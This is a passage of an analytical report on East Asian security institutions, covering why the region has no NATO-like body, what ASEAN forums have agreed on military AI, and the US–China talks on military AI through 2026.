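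Hemmer and Katzenstein compare NATO with the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) of 1954. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, while SEATO's described an attack only as a threat to peace and safety. SEATO had no unified command, and the State Department tried to avoid the acronym because it invited comparison with NATO. Their best evidence is probably the Korean War, which was fought in Asia but led to a military build-up in NATO, while SEATO excluded South Korea and Taiwan, the two states most exposed to a Chinese attack.

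They admit that the evidence on why officials identified with Europe is sketchy, and they do not claim that identity was the only cause. Officials also expected Europe's great powers to recover and their Asian allies to stay weak. *Historical Antecedents and Post–World War II Regionalism in the Americas* (2020) points out that the United States also entered multilateral security arrangements with Latin American countries after the war, and that none of the usual explanations (collective identity, outside threats or burden-sharing) easily accounts for this.

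Izumikawa's *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System* (2020) argues that the United States sought a collective alliance in East Asia until the early 1960s and that its allies were the main obstacle. This disputes the premise that Washington preferred separate alliances. Cha acknowledges one attempt at a collective alliance, the Pacific Ocean pact of 1950–51, but dismisses it as window dressing. Izumikawa replies that Cha's documents stop in 1953, and that the Eisenhower administration's papers often mention a later plan for "Western Pacific Collective Security".

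Suppose that South Korea can get a great deal of protection from the United States and a little from Japan. A tie with Japan may be worth the anger it causes at home if the American promise of protection is weak, but not if the promise is strong, because South Korea then already has most of the security it needs. Japan and Taiwan make similar calculations. Each government seeks ties with Washington and neglects the others, which produces a hub-and-spokes system even if nobody planned it.

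These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hemmer and Katzenstein's evidence that Washington resisted an Asian NATO comes mainly from the SEATO negotiations, whereas Izumikawa studied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Izumikawa's account is therefore more useful for understanding the flashpoints in north-east Asia. It also implies that Japan and South Korea will work together more when they doubt the United States. In 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, the two countries agreed to pursue cooperation on AI, uncrewed systems and space. Their agreement is consistent with Izumikawa's account, although North Korea's growing arsenal would also explain it.

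Acharya (2005), in a paper also titled *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, instead attributes the lack of a regional security organisation to Asian governments' own ideas. At early postwar meetings, these governments developed a norm against collective defence, which newly independent states associated with control by the old colonial powers. Izumikawa objects that South Korea let an American general command its army and that Japan still hosts American bases, so neither can have been very protective of its sovereignty. The norm seems to explain Southeast Asia better than it explains Japan and South Korea.

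### Why the rivals have no common body

None of this explains why the rivals did not later set up a body that included both sides. In their 2004 article *Regionalism and Critical Junctures*, Calder and Ye trace what they call Northeast Asia's "organization gap" partly to the Korean War. They use "critical juncture" to mean a crisis that breaks up old arrangements and sets a path that later governments find hard to leave.

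When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States sent its navy into the Taiwan Strait, and within months Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other. The 1951 peace conference with Japan in San Francisco took place without either Chinese government or either Korea. For decades afterwards, several of the states that would have had to found a regional body did not recognise each other. Japan recognised the government in Beijing in 1972, the United States did so in 1979 and South Korea followed in 1992. Neither Japan nor the United States has diplomatic relations with North Korea today.

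The Korean War explains the absence of a regional security organisation in its first forty years better than in the next thirty. After 1992 most of these governments could have held talks together, and several tried. The Stimson Center's *The Korean Peninsula's Pivotal Role in the Interregnum Between Two Cold Wars* calls Northeast Asia the prime testing ground for a new order between 1989 and 2024. It concludes that all the attempts failed and that Washington, Tokyo and Seoul could have done little to prevent this. That may be too fatalistic, but it does suggest that something more recent than 1950 has kept the region from forming an organisation.

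Unresolved disputes over history and territory are the usual explanation, though wartime grievances do not automatically prevent an alliance. The Asan Forum's *Keeping Northeast Asia "Abnormal"* notes one such grievance. The Allies divided Germany because it had started the war in Europe, but in Asia they divided Korea, a victim of Japan. Calder and Ye also describe memories of Japanese colonial rule as a constant source of mistrust. But Germany's reputation after 1945 was at least as bad as Japan's, and Hemmer and Katzenstein point out that the United States pushed Europeans much harder to accept Germany than it pushed Asians to accept Japan. Chiang's Nationalist government wanted Japan in an Asian alliance even though it had fought Japan on Chinese soil for years.

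Taiwan's status is a harder problem. China will not join a body that admits Taiwan as a state, and it treats the island's future as an internal matter that other countries should not discuss. But a body without Taiwan would exclude one side of the region's most dangerous dispute. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, includes both by calling its members "economies". A similar arrangement seems unlikely to work for defence, because members would have to discuss whose armed forces may operate in the Taiwan Strait. Still, Taiwan's exclusion does not explain why there is no body for Korea or the East China Sea.

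The unsettled conflicts over Korea and Taiwan are probably the main reason East Asia has no security organisation of its own. China, Japan and South Korea have cooperated on finance and disasters but not on weapons. Memory and identity alone don't explain this difference, because they are much the same whatever officials are discussing. Historical grievances do seem to make it easier for leaders to break off talks.

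### What governments tried

The Six-Party Talks came closest to including everyone. They began in 2003 to end North Korea's nuclear programme, and in February 2007 the six governments created five working groups. Russia chaired one on a "Northeast Asia Peace and Security Mechanism", which met a few times and discussed a draft of guiding principles. *Constructing Multilateralism in an AntiRegion* quotes a more ambitious proposal for a permanent body to control armaments and mediate disputes. It also quotes the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted Washington to turn the talks into a five-power organisation without North Korea.

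The working group depended on the nuclear negotiations, which stalled in December 2008 over how to verify what North Korea had declared. North Korea walked out in April 2009 after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch. Fukuyama's version might have continued after the walkout, but it would have excluded North Korea, whose weapons were the reason the others had come together.

South Korea's next attempt, President Park Geun-hye's Northeast Asia Peace and Cooperation Initiative, was launched in 2013. It avoided weapons and started with nuclear safety, health, climate and disaster relief, in the hope that governments would learn to trust each other and move on to harder subjects. Cha records in the 2016 book version of *Powerplay* that the Obama administration openly supported the initiative, which counts against the idea that Washington always blocks regional bodies it does not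 control. But North Korea never took part, and a 2016 decision to station an American missile-defence system in South Korea damaged South Korea's relations with China. Park lost office in 2017, and the next government replaced the initiative with its own.

Cooperation among China, Japan and South Korea produced a lasting organisation. Their leaders first met as a group of three in 1999, beside an ASEAN summit, and held a separate summit in December 2008. The 2008 summit nearly did not happen, because earlier that year a Japanese plan to teach schoolchildren about Japan's claim to Dokdo (Takeshima in Japanese), islets that South Korea controls, had wrecked a visit by the South Korean president. Then the financial crisis spread from the United States and hurt all three export economies, which gave the leaders a reason to meet. The three countries set up a secretariat in 2011.

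This is good evidence for Calder and Ye's theory, because a crisis made possible what had previously been blocked. Their book *The Making of Northeast Asia* (2010) was more hopeful and described the area as an emerging region. But a shared crisis does not always help. In 2019 the three environment ministries published a joint study that attributed 32 per cent of South Korea's annual fine-dust pollution to China. South Koreans argued that China's share was much higher on the worst days, while China took the figure as proof that most of the dust was local. China then refused to publish any follow-up reports. The financial crisis came from outside the region, whereas a country within the region could be blamed for the dust. A collision between two countries' drones would be more like the dust, and the findings of any joint investigation would probably be disputed and further reports blocked.

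The secretariat is still working. A new secretary-general, Tatsushi Nishioka of Japan, took office in September 2026 with a South Korean and a Chinese deputy, and their term runs until August 2029. According to The Korea Herald's *FM Cho calls for stronger S. Korea-China-Japan cooperation for regional peace* (2026), its programmes include exchanges between the three countries' citizens, and South Korea's foreign minister asked it to serve as a platform for communication. It has no known military role. In 2010 the three countries' leaders promised to explore a defence dialogue, but no regular one appears to have followed.

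The leaders' summits have fared worse. The latest known one was in Seoul in May 2024. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan if it also threatened Japan's survival. China later curbed exports of critical minerals to Japan. Nippon.com's *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026) suggests that relations had improved little a year later.

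On 17 November 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, held up past cooperation among the three countries as a model for today's crises (Ji, 2026, *Lee invokes past Korea-China-Japan unity as model for today's crises*). Takaichi then went to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, her first visit to China since the dispute began. She and President Xi Jinping shook hands twice but held no talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure*). If the two leaders do not hold talks even at a summit they both attend, their defence ministries are unlikely to discuss drones through the Seoul secretariat.

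### Cooperation on one side only

The United States, Japan and South Korea are in contact far more often. On 8 September 2026, senior Japanese and South Korean defence officials called three-way cooperation with the United States vital to regional peace (The Korea Herald, *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US*, 2026). The three countries' foreign ministers met later that month (The Korea Times, *Korea, US, Japan reaffirm N. Korea's denuclearization goal, urge dialogue*, 2026) and again on 30 October, when they signed a memorandum on maritime and economic cooperation in the Pacific Arctic (The Korea Times, *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclearization*, 2026).

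The armed forces of the United States, Japan and South Korea share missile warnings, follow a multi-year exercise plan and hold an annual exercise, Freedom Edge, which covers sea, air and missile defence. Officials from the three countries also meet to discuss threats to satellites and responsible behaviour in orbit.

Two wider groupings deal with military AI directly. AUKUS, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but its second strand covers AI and autonomy. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew a mixed group of drones, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. No East Asian state belongs to AUKUS, although its members have considered Japan as a partner on particular projects. The AI Partnership for Defense is a looser grouping, which the Pentagon started in 2020 with a dozen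 partners, including Japan and South Korea, to discuss ethics, data and AI adoption. Singapore joined a year later. The partnership sets no binding rules, and China is not a member.

The argument for this cooperation is that it deters attacks. North Korea has to assume that Japan, South Korea and the United States will share radar data on its missiles, and China has to assume that an attack on one ally could bring in others. Common practices also reduce accidents between allies, since a Japanese destroyer's crew is less likely to misread an American drone if the two navies have trained with it.

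Critics reply that American alliances harden the division. North Korea denounced the first Freedom Edge exercise in 2024 as part of an "Asian version of NATO", and China has used similar language about the alliances. Both governments had their own reasons to arm, so their complaints don't prove that the exercises caused anything. The alliances also don't rule out contact with rivals, since all those that survive today already existed when the 2007 working group met and the 2008 summit was held.

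AI may strengthen the critics' case, however. When allies share data and software, each may need the others' consent before explaining to China how a system works. A government may therefore no longer be free to offer a rival some reassurance on its own.

The hub-and-spoke alliances also remain unequal. Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin* reports that in November 2026 President Trump held three-way talks with Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then briefed Japan's Takaichi on them in a 20-minute conversation.

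### Separate channels for connected risks

Ariga finds a further weakness even in the allies' cooperation, which is divided by domain although the dangers cross domains. Missile defence, space, cyber security and defence industry each have their own meetings and officials. If someone broke into the computers of a satellite ground station and missile-warning data stopped arriving, cyber officials would handle the intrusion, the space dialogue would cover the satellite, and the missile-warning channel would deal with the missing data. No single group would be responsible for the whole problem, and commanders might have only minutes to decide whether they were seeing a fault, espionage or the start of an attack. Taiwan is worse off because it is outside the American alliance frameworks in the region and has no formal multilateral channel for such risks.

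Instead of a new treaty, Ariga proposes regular talks between mid-level defence and intelligence officials, which might outlast changes of leader, and a shared agenda on corrupted data, ambiguous interference and shrinking decision times. Governments would also agree how to consult each other when a cyber or space incident affects strategic systems, and practise this in existing exercises.

These steps are sensible and fairly inexpensive, and allies who can recognise their own false alarms are less likely to fire on another country. But the institutions Ariga would build on mostly link the United States with its partners. If the ground station were Japanese, China would be an obvious suspect, but none of these channels includes a Chinese official whom the others could ask.

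## What have ASEAN and the wider Asian defence forums agreed on military AI?

Chinese and American officials attend the same ASEAN-led security meetings, but the governments represented there have agreed on very little about military AI. The main text is a three-page statement that ASEAN's own defence ministers adopted in February 2025. In July 2026 a wider group that includes China, the United States and North Korea adopted a single sentence on the subject. Neither text limits any weapon or requires a government to tell its neighbours what it is deploying.

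### How ASEAN makes decisions

ASEAN's eleven members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. They also promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, under the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation that the founding members signed in 1976. These rules hold together governments with little in common. The Philippines is an American ally and has a dispute with China, while Laos and Cambodia are close to China, and Myanmar's army seized power in 2021. But consensus also means that a joint text on weapons can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept.

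ASEAN leads four forums that could deal with military AI.

| Forum | Who attends | Members | What it produces | Text on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM (since 2006) | Defence ministers | The eleven ASEAN states | Joint statements, shared projects | Statement of February 2025 |
| ADMM-Plus (since 2010) | Defence ministers | ASEAN, Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea, United States | Joint statements, exercises, seven experts' working groups | None known |
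| ASEAN Regional Forum, or ARF (since 1994) | Foreign ministers | All of the above, North Korea, the European Union and several others | Plans of action, workshops | One line in a plan of July 2026 |
| East Asia Summit (since 2005) | Heads of government | Same as the ADMM-Plus | Leaders' declarations | None known |

None of the four can inspect a member's forces or punish a government that ignores a joint statement. The East Asia Summit has the most political influence, but its leaders do not appear to have adopted anything on military AI. Their anniversary declaration of October 2025 covered dialogue, multilateralism and international law, according to Free Press Journal's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration Adopted At 20th East Asia Summit*.

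### The statement of February 2025

When ASEAN's defence ministers met in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025, they acknowledged that their own forces are already building AI into military applications (ASEAN, 2025). Priyandita gives earlier examples in *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*. Singapore had taken autonomous ground vehicles and drones to an exercise in the United States in 2023, and Indonesia, though far behind Singapore, was acquiring 13 long-range radars with AI.

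The ministers name the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. This is fairly frank for a group that usually prefers to discuss disasters and pandemics. These risks cover much of what went wrong in the hypothetical incident between states A and B.

The ministers are more careful about human control. They recognise that armed forces need safeguards, including some that concern human judgement and control when force is used. But this sentence is in the preamble, which sets out the ministers' beliefs, and not in the list of their commitments. Its wording is also loose enough to cover both a rule that an officer must approve every shot and an afternoon's training course. Six months later, a researcher from Brunei's defence ministry described the statement as underscoring "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a phrase that does not appear in it. Each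 government can read its own policy into wording like this, which probably made the statement easier to adopt.

The ministers make four commitments:

1. They will promote accountable and responsible use of AI, and ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines".
2. They will promote cooperation that raises their forces' technological capabilities and narrows the gaps between members. The methods include training, joint research and the transfer of technology on agreed terms.
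3. They will build up shared knowledge, partly through existing bodies such as the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network and a cybersecurity centre in Singapore.
4. They will encourage the working groups of the ADMM-Plus to take up AI "where appropriate".

The promise on accountability is the most useful. If A and B were both ASEAN members, A's government could not excuse its patrol vessel's behaviour by blaming the software. That might help in the diplomatic argument afterwards, but it would not help B's captain, who has two minutes to work out what the vessel is doing. The ministers also did not provide any way to establish the facts once the vessel had sunk.

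The second and third commitments mainly help armed forces adopt AI. This can reduce some risks, because officers who understand a system are less likely to trust it blindly, and a navy that knows how its neighbour's drones behave has less reason to fear them. But wider adoption also puts more autonomous systems in the same crowded waters, and the ministers set no common rule for encounters between them.

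The statement does not limit any weapon or its use. Members don't have to notify others before they send out an autonomous vessel, or report an accident afterwards. There are no deadlines, and no official is responsible for following up. The ministers noted UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI but did not turn it into regional duties. The statement covers only Southeast Asia, so China, Japan, the two Koreas, Taiwan and the United States are not parties to it, although they are the rivals at most of the region's flashpoints. The fourth commitment was meant to reach some of them through the working groups, but ASEAN's ministers can only encourage those groups because the eight partners have to agree too.

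### Proposals for a code

The most detailed ideas for filling these gaps came from the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a body of think tanks and defence colleges that advises the ADMM. It counts as Track 2, although many of its delegates are serving officers. Representatives of nine ASEAN states discussed military AI in Pattaya, Thailand, in August 2025. Cambodia, which had fought a short border war with Thailand the month before, was not represented.

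NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records that several speakers wanted much more than the ministers had agreed. A speaker from Indonesia's defence university proposed a binding code of conduct with limits on operations. A Malaysian general favoured binding regional policies in the long term, and a Vietnamese colonel wanted a code that would give the field a legal foundation. An Indonesian brigadier general proposed a permanent working group under the ADMM to write standards.

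The joint recommendations kept the idea of a code but dropped binding force and operational limits. The delegates asked the ADMM to develop a code of responsible military AI, a code of practice and a long-term roadmap, and to consider a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats. Consensus weakened the proposals even though the delegates were advisers who could not commit their governments. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar told the meeting that consensus and non-interference preserve unity and trust but can slow the adoption of strong security strategies.

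Abdul Rahman (2025), a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, argued in *AI in Defence* that ASEAN's armed forces should consider how to proceed on AI before their ministers met again. Abdul Rahman also spoke at Pattaya and made more modest suggestions than most. The existing cyber bodies could monitor AI risks and send their findings to defence ministries. Defence officials could start talking to ASEAN's civilian working group on AI governance. Armed forces could try AI in non-combat work with the ADMM-Plus, and exercises that include AI could help officials design confidence-building measures.

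Starting with exercises seems sensible. If officers from two navies have watched the same software misidentify a fishing boat as a patrol ship, they can write a rule about that specific error. A code drafted without that experience would probably repeat the Penang statement at greater length. But disaster relief exercises don't reproduce the conditions that matter most, such as jamming and a captain who suspects an attack.

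### From Kuala Lumpur to Cebu

ASEAN's defence ministers next met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. Their declaration only "welcomes" the AI statement and summarises it as promoting collaboration to improve collective defence capabilities in AI (ASEAN, 2025). The summary does not mention the arms race or human control. The ministers adopted a roadmap for the cyber defence network, along with plans for a search and rescue exercise, undersea infrastructure security and cooperation on military history. They did not adopt a code on AI, but the advisers had met only two months earlier, and ASEAN seldom moves that fast.

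The eight partners, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Russia, joined them the next day. The resulting November statement by the ADMM-Plus (2025) does not mention AI, although ASEAN had in February encouraged the forum's working groups to discuss it. The statement also describes members' contributions to practical cooperation as voluntary and nonbinding. None of the seven working groups is devoted to AI. The closest is the one on cyber security, and most of the others deal with subjects such as military medicine and landmine clearance.

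In Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025), Abdul Rahman urged Malaysia to work with the Philippines to keep AI on the agenda after the Philippines took over as ASEAN chair for 2026. The Philippines has made a promising start. Its defence department named AI among its key areas for the year, according to Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN*.

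However, the only new regional text on military AI known from 2026 came from foreign ministers. At the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) meeting in Manila in July, they launched a ten-year programme, the *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026). One of its more than sixty action lines commits participants to promote cooperation on emerging technologies, including lethal autonomous weapons and military AI. That action line links the work on autonomous weapons to the UN expert talks in Geneva.

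The forum behind this sentence has an unusually wide membership. The chair's statement records that all participants sent ministers or representatives, which would include North Korea (ASEAN, 2026).

The plan commits participants to almost nothing on military AI. They carry it out voluntarily and by consensus, at "a pace comfortable to all". The ministers promised action lines that would be "specific, actionable and measurable", but the one on military AI gives no way to judge in 2036 whether governments have promoted enough cooperation. The chair's statement mentions AI only in connection with cybersecurity. It also lists 18 meetings and workshops from the previous year, none with AI in its title. Many of the reports from such meetings were unfinished, and the ministers gave the organisers until 1 December to submit them.

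The same plan has a better model for cybersecurity. The ARF keeps a directory of contacts in each government, and participants are supposed to update it every year and test whether the connections work. The results go to a meeting of officials. The measure is small, but it is specific and somebody checks it. A similar list of officers who can answer questions about uncrewed vessels would be more useful to B's headquarters than the plan's current line on military AI.

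ASEAN's defence ministers met again in Cebu, the Philippines, on 28 October 2026. Angeles (2026), in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus*, reports that they adopted two texts, one for the fiftieth anniversary of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and one for the twentieth anniversary of the ADMM. Both reaffirmed shared principles, regional cooperation and ASEAN's central role, and the report mentions no new commitment on AI. When the partners joined on 29 October, the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, set out three priorities: international law, practical cooperation (mostly at sea), and food and energy security. AI seems to have become a lower priority during the year, perhaps because the Philippines had more urgent problems. Its sailors had fought Chinese sailors in July, and war in the Middle East was disrupting energy supplies.

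China sent only its defence attaché in Manila, a navy officer named Yang Lei, who could not negotiate rules on drones. Chinese state media called him the lowest-ranking representative Beijing had ever sent to the ADMM-Plus. The state newspaper Global Times gave part of the reason in *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026), where Chinese experts complained that the Philippines was using the meeting to publicise the South China Sea dispute and that the meeting had become an exercise in building blocs.

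### The American framework and Singapore's year as chair

The biggest proposal in Cebu came from US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who suggested a US–ASEAN framework for defence cooperation to mark fifty years of formal relations in 2027. He described it as a practical guide to cooperation "over the next several years" (Angeles, *US proposes defense cooperation framework with ASEAN*, 2026). He also wanted better monitoring of activity at sea and closer coordination between navies (CNA, *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit*, 2026).

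By early November, Washington had not given details of the US-ASEAN defence framework. The analysts Cepeda (2026) interviewed for *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* expected it to cover training and maritime security, but not to promise collective defence. One of them, Gregory Poling of CSIS, guessed that it would tie together existing programmes for training, arms sales and building up partner forces. The Philippines called a strong American presence necessary for peace. Malaysia and Thailand welcomed the framework more cautiously, and a Thai spokesperson warned that it should not worsen strategic competition. Indonesia had not publicly responded.

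Nothing known about the framework suggests that it would contain rules on military AI. It could still do a lot to spread the technology, because software that can pick a suspicious ship out of thousands is an obvious tool for monitoring the sea. Southeast Asian navies might receive American AI, along with American assumptions about how operators should use it, before ASEAN has written its own code. China would not be part of the arrangement, and monitoring China would be one of the software's main uses.

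Singapore will chair the defence meetings in 2027 and has offered to facilitate the framework. It leads the region in research on the subject, hosts the ADMM's cybersecurity centre and probably has the most advanced military AI in ASEAN, so it is better placed than most members to propose a code. In Cebu, its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, spoke of building an "overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties" (AsiaOne, *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines*, 2026). Singapore's defence ministry presents the American framework as one arrangement among several, alongside naval exercises with China, India and Russia. It has not publicly committed to a text on AI, and work on the framework may take up much of the diplomatic effort a text would need.

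### The Xiangshan Forum and the Shangri-La Dialogue

Defence officials also meet at two large annual conferences outside ASEAN. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies runs the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore. Ministers from the United States and its allies attend, and China usually sends a delegation, though its rank varies. China hosts the other conference, the Xiangshan Forum, in Beijing. Ministers give speeches and hold private meetings at both, but neither is designed for negotiating agreements.

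At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2026, the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, called for international cooperation on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and urged countries to oppose exclusive blocs. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* quotes him as saying that "action is the key and outcomes the ultimate measure". Six weeks later his ministry sent an attaché to the meeting in Cebu. China may prefer a forum whose agenda it controls, as governments often do. But most of the countries with which China would need rules for drones were at Cebu, and Dong could have proposed some there.

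The Beijing Xiangshan Forum was notable mainly for who attended. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that Kim Kang-il, a North Korean vice defence minister, was there, as was Singapore's Chan. North Korea has no seat at the ADMM-Plus and sends diplomats to the ARF, so foreign defence officials rarely get to meet its military leaders. Feng and Li (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security*, describe American and Iranian representatives in one discussion and Russians and Ukrainians together on a panel. They write for Global Times, which has good reason to flatter the forum, but they are unlikely to have invented who took part. Feng and Shen (2026) note in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* that the programme included military technology. No agreement on AI is known to have followed.

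The same is true of the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2026, where ASEAN's defence ministers met for breakfast. MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Emphasise Importance of Free and Open Flows Amidst Disruption* is about exercises for disaster relief and sharing information at sea. Indonesia was due to host one of these exercises in September, with forces from the ADMM-Plus. Abdul Rahman's suggestion about AI could be tried at an exercise like this with little extra effort.

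### Are these forums only talk?

ASEAN's forums are easy to criticise on military AI. Nearly two years after the Penang statement, they have no code, no dedicated working group and no timetable for either.

Batongbacal (2023), in *CBMs and New Technologies in Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific*, helps to explain why, although he wrote before the statement. Most Southeast Asian governments are modernising their armed forces, and many see attempts to regulate new weapons as interference with their sovereignty or as a way to keep them weak. They have little say over hypersonic missiles, which only great powers can afford, but autonomous weapons are relatively cheap and many suppliers sell them. So the weapons a regional agreement could most plausibly cover are also the ones these governments most want to buy. Batongbacal adds that many of these governments expect the major powers to manage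 the flashpoints, which gives them another reason not to take the lead.

Defenders reply that the forums at least bring rivals together. Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, argued in 2025 that the ADMM-Plus remained relevant because it allowed governments to hear and acknowledge differing views (Malay Mail, 2025). This is true, but the benefit depends on who attends. A minister who knows his counterpart might call him before a clash at sea gets worse, but he is less likely to call an attaché.

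The other argument for the forums is that they build capacity. Batongbacal counts more than 343 confidence-building activities under the ADMM-Plus by 2022. That figure measures activity, and he admits that it is hard to show how the ARF's dialogues have helped in any particular dispute. Still, a small navy with no specialists in military AI cannot negotiate rules for it, let alone check whether others follow them. Training is slow, but it may be necessary before states can agree on stricter rules.

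His most useful suggestion is to give the forums different jobs. In the ARF, countries with advanced weapons could brief the others on what they do, without asking anyone to sign anything. The ADMM could go further and consider inspections or limits on deployment, because its members have roughly comparable weapons and the ministers attend in person. A first step could be simply to find a willing partner and add an item to the next agenda, which makes the lack of progress since February 2025 harder to excuse. Even if the consensus rule blocks a treaty, three or four willing navies could still exchange notices about their drones.

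### The five tests

| Test | ADMM statement (2025) | ADMM-Plus | ARF plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals members? | Only Southeast Asian ones | Most, but not North Korea or Taiwan | All except Taiwan |
| Is it binding? | Political promise only | No text on AI; cooperation is voluntary | Voluntary |
| Is it precise? | Only on accountability, and barely | Nothing to judge | No |
| Does anyone check compliance? | No | No | No |
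| Has it worked under strain? | No known case involving AI | China sent an attaché in 2026 | No known case involving AI |

The scores fall as membership widens. ASEAN's eleven members agreed on three pages about military AI, while the ASEAN Regional Forum, which includes nearly every rival, agreed on only one sentence. The Xiangshan Forum and the Shangri-La Dialogue score well on membership, but they have adopted no rules to assess on the other tests.

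The best evidence of how ASEAN's defence institutions perform under strain comes from a conflict unrelated to AI. Two members of the ADMM, Thailand and Cambodia, fought each other in July 2025. That October they agreed to let an ASEAN team of volunteers from member states observe their ceasefire, which the ministers in Kuala Lumpur welcomed. The observers did not prevent fighting from resuming in December. Still, the two governments had accepted outside monitoring of their soldiers on a disputed border, though only after dozens of deaths. No ASEAN member has accepted nearly as much scrutiny of its drones.

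## What have the United States and China agreed on military AI?

The United States and China can agree on rules without ASEAN's consensus, and on paper they have gone a little further than the region's forums. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later, according to the US Treasury secretary, the presidents agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. None of this is legally binding, and no published Chinese or joint text confirms the Treasury secretary's account.

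### From San Francisco to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI. Press reports before the meeting had raised hopes of a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and armed drones, but the presidents announced no such pledge.

Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the only round of talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the exchanges as in-depth and constructive, but the two governments sounded less satisfied at the time. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies, and they issued no joint statement. Diplomats and White House staff led the talks, so the people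 who buy and operate weapons had a minor role at most.

Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. They also called for developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, a phrase open to many interpretations.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the clearest thing the two countries have agreed on military AI, but it covers only the final decision to use them, not the software that would alert a president to incoming missiles. The United States has had a broader policy since 2022, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision. If Chinese early-warning software wrongly identified a satellite launch as an attack, and Xi believed the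 warning and ordered a strike, a human would still have controlled the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

The sentence probably required neither side to change its plans, since there is no sign that either meant to let software launch a nuclear weapon. But it publicly commits China to a position that it had not previously stated jointly with the United States. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Fudan University records that the second round of talks never reached the agenda, leaving the dialogue at a standstill.

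### "Strategic stability" in Beijing

The subject came up again with Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and China used almost the same phrase. In nuclear strategy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis or keep building up its forces, so the phrase might look like a commitment to restraint.

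Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, finds that the two governments meant different things by the term. Washington wanted competition calm enough to allow trade deals. For Beijing, stability also required the United States to respect China's "core interests", above all on Taiwan. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, notes that China's idea of stability is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. The difference matters for AI because China could see an American arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of the relationship under which the AI talks take place.

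Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detail, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". As Fudan University points out, this defined the problem as criminals and terrorists and left out the two governments' own behaviour. A shared enemy makes agreement easier, but state militaries are the forces most likely to misuse AI against each other in the Taiwan Strait.

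Trump's AI adviser had moved to a part-time role in March, and trade negotiators were already discussing AI with their Chinese counterparts, which helps explain why Bessent, the Treasury secretary, spoke on this. Bessent also has the president's attention and knows China's chief negotiator, Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Those connections matter because the two countries' leaders run the relationship, though neither Bessent nor He commands military forces.

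### The Washington summit's two texts

Officials spent the summer preparing a new round of talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first American–Chinese AI dialogue under the Trump administration. The resulting talks look more like an extra item at a trade meeting. Bessent, He and the US trade representative met in New York on 20 September to discuss the economy, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI part a single sentence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel in that weekend's meetings.

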